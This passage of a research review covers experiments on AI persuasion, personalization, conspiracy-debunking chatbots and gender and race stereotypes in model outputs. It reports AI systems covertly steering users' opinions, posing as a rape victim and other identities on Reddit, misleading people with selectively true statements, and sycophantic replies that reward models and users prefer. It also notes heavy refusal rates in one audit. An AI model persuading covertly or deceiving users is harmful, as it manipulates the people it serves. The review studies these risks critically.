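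Comments by human users earned deltas 2.7% of the time, and the researchers presented the AI comments' higher rate as evidence that AI is far more persuasive than humans. The comparison favors the AI because each of its comments was chosen from 16 candidates and could claim any personal experience that suited the argument. The researchers also excluded more than half of their 1,061 posts because the posts had since been deleted. A delta is a public acknowledgement of a changed view, given in a forum for people willing to reconsider, and the researchers didn't measure users' opinions before or afterwards.

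None of these people had agreed to take part in an experiment. In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) reported that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and that one had accused members of a religious group of causing hundreds of deaths. The researchers had told the moderators that they reviewed every comment to make sure it was not harmful. Comments like these could appeal to prejudices about those groups, but the researchers' abstract doesn't report whether they earned more deltas than the other comments.

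According to the CMV Mod Team, the university's ethics commission had approved arguments based on values, and the researchers switched to personalized ones without consulting it. The researchers defended the secrecy by saying that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the information scientist Casey Fiesler, who called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". A data-protection official told SWI swissinfo.ch that she was concerned about the apparent profiling of users.

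The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It first argued that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate, but later said the results would not be published, as reported in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

### Eight weeks with a quietly persuasive chatbot

A company that runs a popular chatbot could try to persuade users by changing the chatbot's instructions, without needing fake accounts. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, which attracted attention at once. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a subtler approach in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, with a group of participants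 who knew they might encounter persuasive content.

The researchers built a chatbot with web search, voice and other familiar features, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups for another eight weeks and paid them to have at least ten conversations a week. In the stealth group, the chatbot argued against each person's prior view on universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The researchers told it to wait for a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or taxes, and then add one or two sentences, at most once per conversation. The other two groups used the same chatbot without these instructions, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

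The eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations towards the chatbot's side (95% interval 0.000 to 0.069), and the single conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month, the stealth persuasion would shift about 1% of votes and the single conversation about 21%.

The main obstacle was getting basic income into the conversation. Velez and colleagues had chosen the subject because it is relevant to work, money and automation, and they expected the chatbot to mention it to nearly everyone. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned it to only a third of the stealth group. They then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to the chatbot's home page for all groups, which raised the figure to 60% by the end. The chatbot still mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations.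 Other political subjects would have been harder to bring up, since immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

Missed exposure explains only part of the gap. Among people who completed the final survey, being in the stealth group raised the chance of hearing the assigned argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people whom the argument reached. Missed exposure therefore accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold gap, leaving a factor of about five.

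The weakness of a passing remark probably explains part of the rest. In a typical stealth conversation that mentioned basic income, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the openly persuasive one. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as the third with the fewest, but their opinions did not shift any more.

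Timing may also matter. Participants answered the questions immediately after the open conversation, whereas days or weeks could have passed since a stealth remark. The researchers planned a follow-up survey but did not run it, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 would have lasted.

An earlier test on the same platform suggests that covert instructions can work when the subject does come up. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either argued that social media was good for mental health or gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the balanced one. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and no longer distinguishable from zero after nine weeks.

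### What the result implies for an agreeable chatbot

The stealth chatbot always argued against the user's existing view, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about a chatbot that agrees with it. Agreeing may be easier, because the chatbot only has to go along with an opinion the user has already stated. A sycophantic chatbot could also endorse its user's opinions on every subject they raise, not just one policy.

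A chatbot that shared its users' opinions would probably also lose the company less goodwill than the stealth chatbot did, though the researchers did not test one. The stealth group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did, and they were less willing to recommend it or continue using it, each by a little over 0.1 standard deviations. But they did not use it significantly less during the eight weeks.

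The researchers also took 437 messages to which the chatbot had replied with a stealth remark, generated an openly persuasive reply to each, and had a reward model score both. The stealth reply scored higher in 67% of the pairs, and in 80% of those where the open reply mentioned basic income. A developer who selected replies by such scores would tend to discard the openly persuasive ones. It is unclear from the scores whether the open replies were marked down for contradicting the user or for straying from the question.

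If only one conversation in 300 touches on immigration, a chatbot also rarely has a chance to endorse anyone's view of immigrants. A survey like this one might detect little effect from agreement, since strong supporters of a policy already score near the top of the scale. Agreement could still make them more certain or give them arguments for their view. Measuring those changes would require questions about people's confidence and reasons as well as their support. The questions on basic income also did not address prejudice.

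### Five days of personalized advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether knowing more about a user makes an assistant more influential. The stealth experiment didn't test this, because all its participants could bring their preferences from another chatbot. The Google DeepMind researchers had 992 people talk to a language model about personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's model had no information about them from earlier sessions. Another group's model received summaries of their previous conversations, as a chatbot with a memory does, and a third group's received a profile based on a long questionnaire about their personality, life and hobbies. The sessions were paid and the topics were assigned, but they were closer to the repeated use of a personal assistant than a single conversation is.

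Participants noticed the personalization, but it had little effect. As the days passed, people felt closer to the model and rated it as more competent and useful, at about the same rate in all three groups. On the last day, they had to suggest unusual uses for a household object and could earn a bonus for plausible answers. Those with a personalized model accepted no more of its impossible suggestions than the others did. The researchers designed the experiment to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones.

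On the first day, people with a personalized model were less inclined to follow its advice, by 0.35 standard deviations in the memory group and 0.41 in the questionnaire group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model may feel presumptuous if it seems to know someone too soon. But the memory group's model had only instructions to personalize and no earlier conversations to draw on, so in that group at least, the difference must have come from the model's conversational style rather than from information about the user. Willingness to follow advice rose in every group over the five days, and the questionnaire group partly caught up.

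Memory may also have encouraged people to reveal more. The number of personal details in their messages rose faster in the memory group than in the control group, although both groups described their conversations as equally intimate. This result was exploratory and not corrected for multiple comparisons, and the difference in the average number of details fell just short of statistical significance. If it holds up, an assistant with memory would gradually collect more personal information for tailoring its responses without users noticing that they were revealing more.

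The experiment did not measure political opinions or attitudes to groups, or vary how readily the model agreed with people. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that future research study users' views and the model's agreeableness together, because a model that knows a user's outlook could use it to give the advice the user most wants to hear.

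## Using a person's own reasons to argue against a belief

An AI system that knows what someone believes can also use that knowledge to argue against the belief. The best-known experiments on this concern conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) proposed an explanation for why these beliefs resist evidence. Believers often know a lot about their theory, and each has their own reasons for it, so a standard rebuttal may never mention the evidence that convinced them. This is simpler than the explanation many psychologists have accepted, which is that the beliefs meet a need, such as a wish for certainty or control.

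### How the conspiracy dialogues work

In two experiments, American adults described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had led them to it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each belief into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers excluded anyone who gave a rating below 50. They randomly assigned the rest to talk to the model about either their theory or something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

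In the treatment group, the model received the participant's theory, reasons and rating, along with instructions to argue against the theory. Someone who thinks the Moon landings were faked because the flag seems to wave might get an explanation of how a flag moves without air. The participant could then object or bring up something else. After three rounds, which took about eight minutes, the participant rated the original sentence again.

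In the first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group (95% interval 13.8 to 19.7). About 27% of the treatment group finished below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. In the second experiment, the difference was 12.3 points. The researchers contacted the first group of participants again after ten days and two months and found no significant change in belief since the end of the conversation.

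Belief in other conspiracy theories also fell by about 3 points, and most of that drop remained after two months. But people may not have become better at judging claims. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports that similar conversations weakened false beliefs without lastingly improving people's ability to tell true from false.

These figures are as first published. In 2026 *Science* issued an expression of concern about the article. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and a coding error had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, with 2,044 people in the main analysis. The average reduction was still about 20% of the initial belief and still lasted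 two months. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

Later trials have mostly found smaller effects. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion* cites a review in which nine trials reduced conspiracy beliefs by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 1.15 and 0.79 in the two original experiments. The original figures look large partly because those experiments included only believers, whose ratings all lay in the upper half of the scale. The standard deviation in such a group is about 15 points. In a more mixed group it might be 25 points, and the same 16.8-point drop would then be 0.67 standard deviations.

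Most of these theories are about events such as the Kennedy assassination, so the results concern belief in general and not prejudice.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

A conversation like this could work because of the evidence, the polite attention, the length of the replies or the impression that a machine is neutral. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed these features one at a time in an experiment with 1,290 people and GPT-4. They tested the role of conversation in another experiment, with 903 people and GPT-5.2.

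| Version | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Model told to use no evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| Standard conversation | 14.6 |
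| One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something unrelated | 1.4 |

Only the version without evidence was clearly less effective than the standard conversation. There, the model still told people that their theory was false, but it relied more on stories and on the harm that conspiracy beliefs can do. Belief also fell further in conversations with more factual argument, but not in those with more rapport or more appeals to empathy.

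The tests could reliably detect only large differences, of about 6 or 7 points in the first experiment, so disclosing the AI's aim or presenting the conversation as a debate could have removed a third of the effect without the researchers noticing. In the second experiment, which was more precise, a single message had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation (95% interval 58% to 101%).

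Deference to machines doesn't explain the results well either. Participants who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but belief still fell by about 11 points among those with low trust. In an experiment with 955 people, *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* compared a messenger presented as an AI with one presented as a human. Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that the conversations reduced belief in both cases.

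Methods other than presenting evidence may also work. The chatbot in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* prompted people to reflect on the uncertainties in their own theory, and they too became less convinced of it.

### Is it the prior or the evidence?

In *Just the Facts*, every version that argued against the theory was tailored to the person's own reasons, including the single message. Nobody received a well-argued rebuttal that ignored those reasons, so the study doesn't establish that an AI system that knows someone's reasons can persuade them much more effectively than one that doesn't.

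There was no comparison with a mismatched message, such as one written for someone who doubts the Moon landings for different reasons. If a mismatched message reduced belief as much as the tailored one did, good evidence about the Moon landings would be enough to reduce belief without tailoring.

One experiment comes close to this comparison. After the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested conversations with 789 Americans, some of whom thought the attempt was faked or an inside job. The conversations reduced these beliefs by 0.38 standard deviations compared with control participants, who either read a fact sheet or discussed something irrelevant. But the fact sheet was not a conversation and may not have covered the same evidence, so tailoring may not explain the difference.

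An AI system can tailor its argument to which theory a person believes and to why they believe it. The argument has to address the right theory, since evidence about the Moon landings won't help someone who thinks the government is hiding aliens. Most of the benefit of tailoring may come from this match. In the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, every conversation was already about the right issue, and telling the model the participant's opinion and reasons increased persuasion by less than a point.

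Reasons may matter more for conspiracy theories than for policies. A conspiracy theory is a factual claim that often rests on specific supposed evidence, while an opinion on taxes may rest on values that facts can't contradict. But people may also invent reasons for beliefs they already hold, and so give up a piece of evidence without giving up the theory. Costello and colleagues tested this by leaving the participant's evidence out of the statement that the participant rated. Belief fell by 13.3 points, at least as much as when the statement included the evidence, so participants had lost confidence in the theory itself and not only in the evidence.

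Some beliefs also tie people to their family, religion or party. Giving up such a belief can strain those ties, and Oktar, a researcher quoted in Nautilus, argues that information alone shouldn't be expected to change it much. The 2024 experiments partly support this view, since belief fell by only about 6 points among people who called their theory extremely important to their worldview. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, though, the effect was not reliably smaller among people whose friends and relatives shared their belief. Participants in all these studies had volunteered for paid surveys, and Costello and colleagues acknowledge that active members of conspiracy groups might respond differently.

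The evidence so far suggests that relevant facts are the main cause of the change in belief. A model that was given the person's reasons but could not use evidence had little effect. It is still unknown how much the person's reasons add once the model has facts about the theory that person believes.

### Arguing for the conspiracy

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, tested whether the method favours the truth, as one might hope if it persuades mainly through facts. They asked 2,724 Americans to each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and randomly assigned GPT-4o to argue for or against it.

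After the researchers removed the model's safeguards, its arguments for the theory raised belief by an average of 13.7 points, and its arguments against the theory lowered belief by 12.1. Ordinary GPT-4o complied almost as readily and was nearly as effective, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. With the safeguards removed, however, large shifts toward the truth were more common than large shifts away from it: 16% of those who heard arguments against the theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8% of those who heard arguments for it.

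In a third experiment, the researchers told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.2 points but raised it by only 4.8. The increase was smaller than before partly because the model failed to argue for the theory in 15% of conversations, sometimes abandoning the case as it brought in facts. Even when it did argue for the theory, it was much less persuasive than before. The remaining effect seems to come from what the researchers call paltering, or misleading people with true statements, for example by leaving out context.

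A persuader who doesn't care about accuracy can therefore use the same kind of conversation to strengthen a belief that someone already partly holds. In the experiment with the safeguards removed, participants rated the arguments for the theory 4.11 out of 5 and the arguments against it 3.84, although the two changed belief by similar amounts. They also found the model that argued for the theory more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. The researchers suggest that participants preferred this model because it affirmed a theory they had chosen as partly credible, while the other model challenged their judgement. The difference could also reflect novelty, since participants said they learned more from the arguments for the theory. Either way, a developer who chose between the two models by users' ratings would pick the one that promotes conspiracy theories.

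After the conversation, if the AI had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second chatbot corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, belief then dropped to about 6 points below where it had started. It is reassuring that people could be talked out of the belief so quickly, but outside an experiment nobody would announce the deception. Because the correction was immediate, the study also can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

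### Conversations about antisemitic beliefs

Conspiracy theories about a social group allow a direct test on prejudice. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who believed at least one of six antisemitic theories, for example that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued against the belief with one group and discussed working from home with another. A third group only read a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

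Belief fell 13.1 points, or 0.64 standard deviations, more after the argument than after the conversation about working from home (95% interval 10.5 to 15.7 points). It also fell 9.3 points more than among people who had only read the statement. That comparison is useful because both groups could tell equally well which answer the researchers would approve of. The effect was about as large as in the original experiments on other conspiracy theories, though weaker among the most antisemitic participants.

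The study also shows how much believers' reasons vary. Of the claims that 112 people made in support of the "Great Replacement", the idea that Jews are plotting to replace white Christians, 60% came from only one person each. A leaflet that answered the ten most common claims would leave most of the claims unanswered. The study had no group that read such a leaflet, so it didn't test whether one would also be less persuasive.

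The conversation changed the belief but, on average, did not significantly change how participants felt about Jews, which they rated from 0 (very unfavourable) to 100 (very favourable). Many already felt favourably towards Jews while believing a conspiracy theory about them. Among the 266 who started below 50, however, the conversation raised ratings by 7.3 points compared with the control conversation (95% interval 3.5 to 11.2), or 0.45 standard deviations. This effect of factual argument is notable because research on reducing prejudice has mostly relied on contact between groups and exercises in empathy.

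Rabb and colleagues estimated that roughly half of both effects remained about five weeks later. They based this estimate on how well each person's immediate change predicted their later change, not on a comparison between randomized groups. When they compared the groups directly, the effect on belief was still significant, but the effect on the feelings of the initially unfavourable participants was not. With so few people in that subgroup, a modest lasting effect could easily go undetected. So far, the evidence that a chatbot can weaken a prejudiced belief for a month is stronger than the evidence that it can make someone dislike a group less for that long.

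### Replies to toxic posts

Outside a survey, people who express prejudice rarely explain their evidence. They post a comment, and someone may reply. Researchers call the reply counterspeech if it challenges or tries to defuse a hateful or abusive post. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) tested what information an AI system should be given before it writes counterspeech.

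The researchers used Llama 2, a small model by current standards, to answer toxic comments from political forums on Reddit, and compared 36 setups. Some versions received only the comment. Others also received up to two earlier messages in the conversation, ten of the user's previous posts, or a summary of the user's style and interests. The researchers trained some versions on typical exchanges from the forums to match their tone, then asked crowdworkers to judge the replies.

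Combining the conversation with the user's own posts made the replies seem more suitable and persuasive, while several other kinds of context made them worse. The combination may have helped because it shows what the person was responding to and how they usually argue.

The crowdworkers had not written the toxic comments, so their ratings measure how a reply looks to an onlooker, not whether it changes the commenter's mind or behaviour. Cima and colleagues cite a field experiment by Bär and colleagues that did measure behaviour. In that experiment, generic warnings reduced later hateful posting, while AI replies tailored to the hateful post could increase toxicity. The setting may explain the contrast with the conspiracy dialogues. Participants in those studies had agreed to a private conversation and had been asked for their reasons, whereas a stranger's pointed public reply can look like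 a provocation.

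## Stereotypes in messages written for particular groups

Most campaigns don't know why a given person believes something. They may know only the person's gender and age, as in the advertisements for the Corsican trail, and a model given only those details has to rely on assumptions about women, men or pensioners. Two audits from 2026 measured how the resulting texts differ. Neither examined what readers believed, so they are evidence about the stereotypes that models apply to an audience, not about messages that appeal to an audience's own prejudices.

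### Climate messages for eight audiences

Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, asked GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large to write short messages promoting either fossil fuels or clean energy. The bare prompts specified only a side to argue, a gender and one of four age groups, for 16 messages per model, one for each combination. The prompts with context added one of five US regions and a theme such as the economy, patriotism or future generations, for 440 messages per model.

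For the bare prompts, Islam counted words from nine lists of gender-typed vocabulary. The agentic list includes *ambitious* and *self-reliant*, the communal list *caring* and *friendly*, and the personal list *home* and *family*. The odds of an agentic word are the number of agentic words divided by the number of words from the other eight lists, after adding 1 to each count to avoid dividing by zero. The odds ratio is the odds in messages to men divided by the odds in messages to women. Suppose the messages to men contain 11 agentic words and 59 from the other lists, and the messages to women contain 5 and 59. With 1 added to each count, the odds are 12/60 and 6/60, so the odds ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means the odds are higher in messages to women.

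Agentic words were relatively more common in messages to men in all three models, with ratios of 4.20 for Mistral, 4.03 for GPT-4o and 1.44 for Llama. Personal words were relatively more common in messages to women, with ratios between 0.40 and 0.44. Communal words, which are stereotypically associated with women, were relatively more common in messages to women only in Llama. But each ratio compares just eight messages to men with eight to women. Three agentic words in the messages to men and none in those to women would give a ratio of 4 if each set also contained 59 other listed words.

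The age results come from four messages per group in each model. Islam reports that warm words peak for people aged 65 and over, but the published ratios are highest for ages 45 to 64 in every model. The ratios are also above 1 for all four age groups, even though a type of word can't be more common in each group than in the other three combined. Such figures are useful for little more than deciding what to look for in a larger sample.

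The prompts with context produced enough text for firmer comparisons. All three models wrote less formally to young adults than to any older group. Llama also wrote more formally to women than to men, but the difference was not significant for the other two models. Some of the words most typical of messages to one gender fit stereotypes, such as *adventure* and *market* for men and *comfort* and *home* for women in GPT-4o's messages. Many others were only forms of address, such as *bro*, *gentleman* and *lady*. One of Mistral's messages to older men said that clean energy would save them cash for fishing trips.

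An automatic classifier also scored the messages on 28 categories of emotion. For two themes, future generations and support for climate policy, Islam lists 25 significant differences between messages to women and messages to men, and the messages to women scored higher in 21 of them. Two themes, three models and 28 categories make 168 comparisons, of which about eight would be expected to be significant by chance. Most of the differences were tiny, but Llama's messages about future generations scored 0.31 for caring when written for women and 0.15 when written for men.

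### The Persuasion Bias Index

Islam also wanted to know whether the models pushed some audiences harder than others, and devised the Persuasion Bias Index to measure this. It is the sum of three scores for each message:

- Agency framing is (*H* − *L*)/(*H* + *L*), where *H* and *L* are the numbers of high-agency and low-agency verbs on an existing word list.
- Modal certainty is (*C* − *D*)/(*C* + *D*), where *C* counts words such as "will" and "must" and *D* counts hedges such as "might" and "could".
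- Imperatives add 0.1 for each command.

One of two invented messages about solar panels reads, "Install solar panels. You will cut your bills and lead your street." If the word list has *install*, *cut* and *lead* as high-agency verbs and *need* as a low-agency verb, this message has three high-agency verbs and no low-agency ones, so it scores 1 for agency. It scores another 1 for certainty because it has one word expressing certainty and no hedges. Its single command adds 0.1, for an index of 2.1.

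The other message is "Think about solar panels. You may need them, and they could cut your bills." *Cut* and *need* cancel out, so agency is 0. Certainty is −1 because the message has two hedges and no certain words. Adding 0.1 for the command gives an index of −0.9.

| Model | Index, women | Index, men | Certainty, women | Certainty, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.56 | −0.19 | −0.06 |
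| Llama 3.3 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.32 | −0.18 |
| Mistral Large | 0.17 | 0.23 | −0.26 | −0.14 |

The most consistent result is that the models hedged more when they wrote to women. The gap in certainty was roughly 0.3 standard deviations and was significant in every model. The gap in the overall index was significant in GPT-4o and Llama but not in Mistral. Contrary to this pattern, messages to women contained slightly more commands, though the difference was significant only in Mistral.

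Agency is the weakest part of the index. Only 70 of Llama's 440 messages contained any verb from the agency list, compared with 298 of GPT-4o's and 241 of Mistral's, and the published averages can be reproduced only by counting the remaining messages as zero. Llama's index therefore mostly measures hedging and commands. In texts this short, a single word can also change the index substantially. Changing "could" to "will" in the second solar message would raise its index from −0.9 to 0.1, an increase more than four times the average gap between the genders in GPT-4o's messages.

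The models' assertiveness did not vary with age in the same way. GPT-4o was most assertive towards people aged 45 to 64 and least assertive towards people over 65, while Mistral showed the reverse. Islam's summary describes messages to the young as more assertive, but no model was most assertive towards young adults, and Llama was least assertive towards them.

Islam also concludes that context amplifies the stereotypes. The audit can't establish this for assertiveness or formality, because Islam judged the 16 messages per model without context too few to test for either, so there is no baseline for comparison. Word choice has a baseline, but it consists of the unstable ratios described above.

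### The same favour from a man and a woman

*Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (Pauli, Barrett and colleagues, 2026) is a broader audit of 13 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and versions of Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. The researchers sent each model 150 requests for personal messages, such as asking a coworker to swap lunch shifts, and 150 for political arguments. They sent each request twice, changing only whether the recipient was male or female. A matched-user test works the same way, but varies the user's belief instead of the recipient's gender.

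GPT-4o then compared the two texts in each pair on 19 qualities, including warmth, directness and appeals to logic or emotion, on a scale from −3 to 3. It judged every pair in both orders, since models often favour whichever text comes first or last.

All 13 models wrote differently for women and men, in line with gender stereotypes. Texts for women tended to be more affectionate, polite and emotional, and texts for men more direct and focused on tasks. In messages inviting a sibling to learn a language with the user, Llama 3.3 cited career benefits to a brother and quality time together to a sister. GPT-5 had a significantly larger gap between texts for women and men than GPT-4.1 on personal messages, so newer models are not necessarily better. GPT-5-mini showed similar patterns in 16 languages, and the size of its gap in each language did not correlate with gender inequality in the countries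 where that language is spoken.

The political arguments differed in their reasons as well as their tone. Llama's arguments against a carbon tax cited grocery bills and single mothers when written for women, and job losses in industries that mostly employ men when written for men. Across all its political arguments, the word *child* appeared 31 times for women and 4 times for men, while *innovation* appeared twice for women and 27 times for men. The study excluded three models from this part because they refused too often. GPT-5 refused 85% of the requests aimed at women and 69% of those aimed at men, so stereotypes, or precautions about them, may also affect whether a model writes a message at all.

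The model that judged the texts could have let its own stereotypes affect the scores. To check, Pauli and colleagues replaced words such as *woman* and *man* in Llama's texts with neutral ones, and the pattern of scores hardly changed. A different judge, from the Qwen family, produced similar results. When people compared pairs of texts, they also picked the text for women as warmer and the one for men as more practical significantly more often than the reverse. However, they agreed little about individual pairs, so a pattern that is clear over hundreds of texts is often hard to see in a single message.

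The size of the gap partly reflects the instructions. Every model was told that it was a skilled rhetorician who knew how to persuade different target groups, which invites it to treat groups differently. Islam explicitly asked for targeted messages. Neither audit measured how much of the gap would remain if a user mentioned a female colleague to an ordinary chatbot.

### Whether the stereotyped version persuades better

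Neither audit measured people's opinions before and after reading its texts. The audits show that models write differently for different groups, but not that the version for women persuades women better. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* makes the same distinction in medicine, where models can easily write a false health claim for a particular group, but whether the targeting makes the claim more persuasive has to be measured separately. The advertisements on Meta's platforms, which relied on the same kind of generalization, did not significantly raise engagement.

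A proper test would randomly assign men and women to read the version written for men, the version written for women or a neutral one. The stereotype would help the persuader only if each gender responded best to its own version. If assertive wording worked best on everyone, the models would be giving women a less persuasive message.

An experiment with human-written messages offers some support for that last possibility. In April 2020, during the first French lockdown, Courbet, Jacquemier and colleagues showed each of 1,116 adults one of twelve messages attributed to President Macron (*Do Health Messages Come from Mars or Venus?*, 2026). All twelve said that people must stay at home, and eleven added an argument. Other people had rated beforehand how masculine or feminine each message seemed. The researchers averaged 11 measures, including how convincing the message was and whether people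 intended to stay at home, into an effectiveness score out of 10.

The most masculine argument, an appeal to authority that categorically asked people to obey, scored highest among men. The most feminine argument, which asked people to help the healthcare workers who were helping them, came third among women and near the bottom among men. But the message with no argument scored highest among women, at 7.13. Among men it scored 6.50, within the 95% interval for the appeal to authority (6.35 to 7.46). Courbet and colleagues recommend the plain message for mixed audiences, and their data don't clearly show that sending men and women different messages would work better. The score combines opinions of the message with intentions and doesn't measure behaviour.

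In an experiment described by UCLA Anderson Review, a third of the men and more than half of the women said that masculine wording in a job advertisement would make them less likely to apply. But MIT Sloan's *Altering gendered language in job postings doesn't help attract more women* reports that changing such wording did not have the hoped-for effect on who applied.

### Companions with an assigned race

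In the cases above, the stereotype comes from the model, but users may supply it themselves with companion chatbots, which people use as friends, partners or confidants. Some services let users choose a companion's identity, and others offer ready-made characters. One ready-made character, Meta's Liv, introduced herself as a "proud Black queer momma of two" and talked about her mother's fried chicken and collard greens. Meta removed its AI profiles in 2025 after critics called Liv a caricature.

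In *Stereotypically Yours*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied how models behave when assigned a race and what users want from the assigned race. They audited three small models by giving them 300 identities that combined race, gender, income and age, and having them answer questionnaires about aggression and submissiveness as each identity. The prompt named a race without describing any traits.

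Every model rated Asian men as more submissive than otherwise identical White men, by 5 to 12 points on a scale from 16 to 80. Ratings of aggression varied by model. On a scale from 29 to 145, Mistral's model rated Indigenous men 32.5 points higher than White men, Hispanic men 24.6 points higher and Black men 21.3 points higher. Qwen's gaps for the same groups were 8 to 10 points. GPT-5-nano showed no reliable gap between any of these groups and White men, but it rated poorer people 13 points more aggressive than people on middle incomes. Wang and colleagues suggest that its developers may have tried to reduce racial stereotypes in particular and left those about class in place.

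To learn how users interpret such portrayals, which an audit can't show, the researchers also interviewed 12 people in the US who used companion chatbots. Each chose a race and gender for a companion running on GPT-5-nano and talked to two versions of it. The researchers instructed one version to act out its race and mention it naturally, and the other to have no race, despite the participant's choice. Participants didn't know which version they were using.

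Some participants were dissatisfied when the character did not fit their expectations. A Black participant complained that a Black character was too meek, saying that Black people "always want to defend themselves". Another participant was pleased that the companion "felt like a woman". Others objected to the portrayal. One found the explicit mentions of race "forced", and another, who thought of Black men as tougher, liked that the version without a race did not act that way.

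Nearly everyone preferred the version without a race. Some thought it played the chosen race better, apparently reading into its answers an identity that its instructions ruled out. The man who found the Black character too meek also said that stereotypes had no place in AI. He may not have thought of his own expectation as a stereotype, so it is risky for developers to rely on what users say about whether they want stereotypes.

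Twelve interviews are too few to show how common these reactions are, and the setting made the reactions more likely. Race hardly affected the conversation when participants in early trials role-played ordinary situations, so the researchers had participants ask about violence, anger and obedience instead.

### Meeting or correcting the user's expectations

People disagree about whether a companion should behave as its user expects a member of the group to behave. Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023), in *One-Size-Fits-All?*, found a similar split over what people consider fair in systems that write text. Some want a system to adapt to social groups because of cultural differences and social norms. Others want it to treat groups identically because they think adaptation is unnecessary, too hard to do well or likely to rest on false assumptions.

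An argument for meeting users' expectations is that they asked for a particular character, and the choice is pointless if it changes nothing. One participant said that without some stereotyping "it's hard to distinguish between different kinds of personas". Several people wanted a companion of their own background because they expected it to understand them. Wang and colleagues add that a system that ignores race is still not neutral, because its default manner is likely to be that of the dominant group.

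The main argument against stereotyped companions is that the people a stereotype describes are not in the conversation and have not agreed to the portrayal. Some participants hoped to use companions to learn how other groups see things. A user who expects Asian people to be submissive and talks every evening to a submissive Asian character may take the character as confirmation. No experiment here tested this. A companion that resembles the user could also be more persuasive on other subjects, and one participant worried that users would trust a companion of their own race too much.

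A companion could correct a stereotype without lecturing the user, by declining to act out the trait. The version without a race did this, and most participants liked it. One participant went further and wanted chatbots to recognize stereotypes and act against them. A compromise would be to allow cultural details, such as food and sport, but not traits such as aggression or obedience. This would exclude the most harmful generalizations, but Liv's collard greens were also a cultural detail, and critics still saw a caricature.

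*Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024) proposes that a model should let identity affect its recommendations only when the user wants personalization, and otherwise make neutral assumptions. This rule would help with an ordinary chatbot that guesses its user's race, but it doesn't settle the case of companions, whose users have explicitly asked for a racial identity. Current models may also struggle to follow it. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) tested models that process speech and found that those that adapted more to a speaker's gender on request also tended to stereotype more when not asked to adapt.

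Wang and colleagues leave the balance to developers but argue that user satisfaction can't be the only test. They suggest asking users how they want race to show, labelling a character's upbringing as fiction and making clear that it does not represent a community. Asking for preferences gives users more control, but it doesn't protect the group if users prefer the stereotype. One participant hoped that a companion would not simply agree with a user who was racist.

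## Chatbots that take the user's side

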